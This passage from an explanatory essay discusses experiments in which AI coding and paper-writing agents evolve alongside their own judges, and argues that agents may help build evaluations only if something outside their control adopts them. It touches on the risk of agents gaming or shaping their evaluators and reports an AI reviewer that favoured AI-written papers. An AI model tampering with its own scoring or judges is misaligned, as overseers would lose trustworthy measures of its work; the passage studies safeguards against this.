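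There was only one run of each kind, and the comparison favours the changing benchmark because the researchers tested nine agents from that run on the held-out problems but only two from the other. Scores in the changing-benchmark run varied widely, with one late agent solving just 11.9%, so having nine chances at a high score instead of two could matter a good deal.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, went further and let the judge change. Their system searches for better coding agents using a benchmark's tests and an AI code reviewer that evolves alongside the agents. The best agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluation. Because the benchmark's tests still counted throughout, this is evidence for adding a changing judge to fixed tests but not for replacing the tests with one.

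The researchers also applied the method to writing scientific papers, where no such tests exist. At about the same search cost, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers from the new system and 21.8% of those from the fixed one. One of the four reviewers came from the new system's own search, and no human reviewers saw the papers, so it is unclear whether the new system's papers were better. The experiment did show that the reviewer from the fixed search accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones, a fault that a lock would have preserved.

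The reply to the case for looser locks is that an evaluation can change without the agent under evaluation having the power to change it. When a teacher revises a marking scheme, the pupils do not get to approve it. Both experimental systems follow this principle. In the Lean study, fixed rules decided when to replace a problem, and neither the proof checker nor the held-out problems were within the agents' reach. Iacob and colleagues had stricter rules, although their agents could write the code for new judges:

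- Each judge stays frozen for a set stretch of the search, so every agent in that stretch faces the same one.
- A new judge takes over only if it scores better on a fixed set of examples with known answers.
- After a change of judge, the software discards every score that depended on the old one.
- The agents cannot edit the software that runs the search and computes the scores, and they never see the final test tasks.

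An agent may therefore help to build its next evaluation, as long as somebody or something outside its control decides whether to adopt it. Making that decision requires a source of correct answers, which becomes harder to find as agents take on work that few people can judge. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of known answers may limit how good a judge can become. To go beyond those answers, they rewarded new paper reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted, whether or not each paper deserved rejection. The resulting reviewer treated human and AI authors about equally but agreed with the known decisions less often than the more lenient reviewer from the fixed search.
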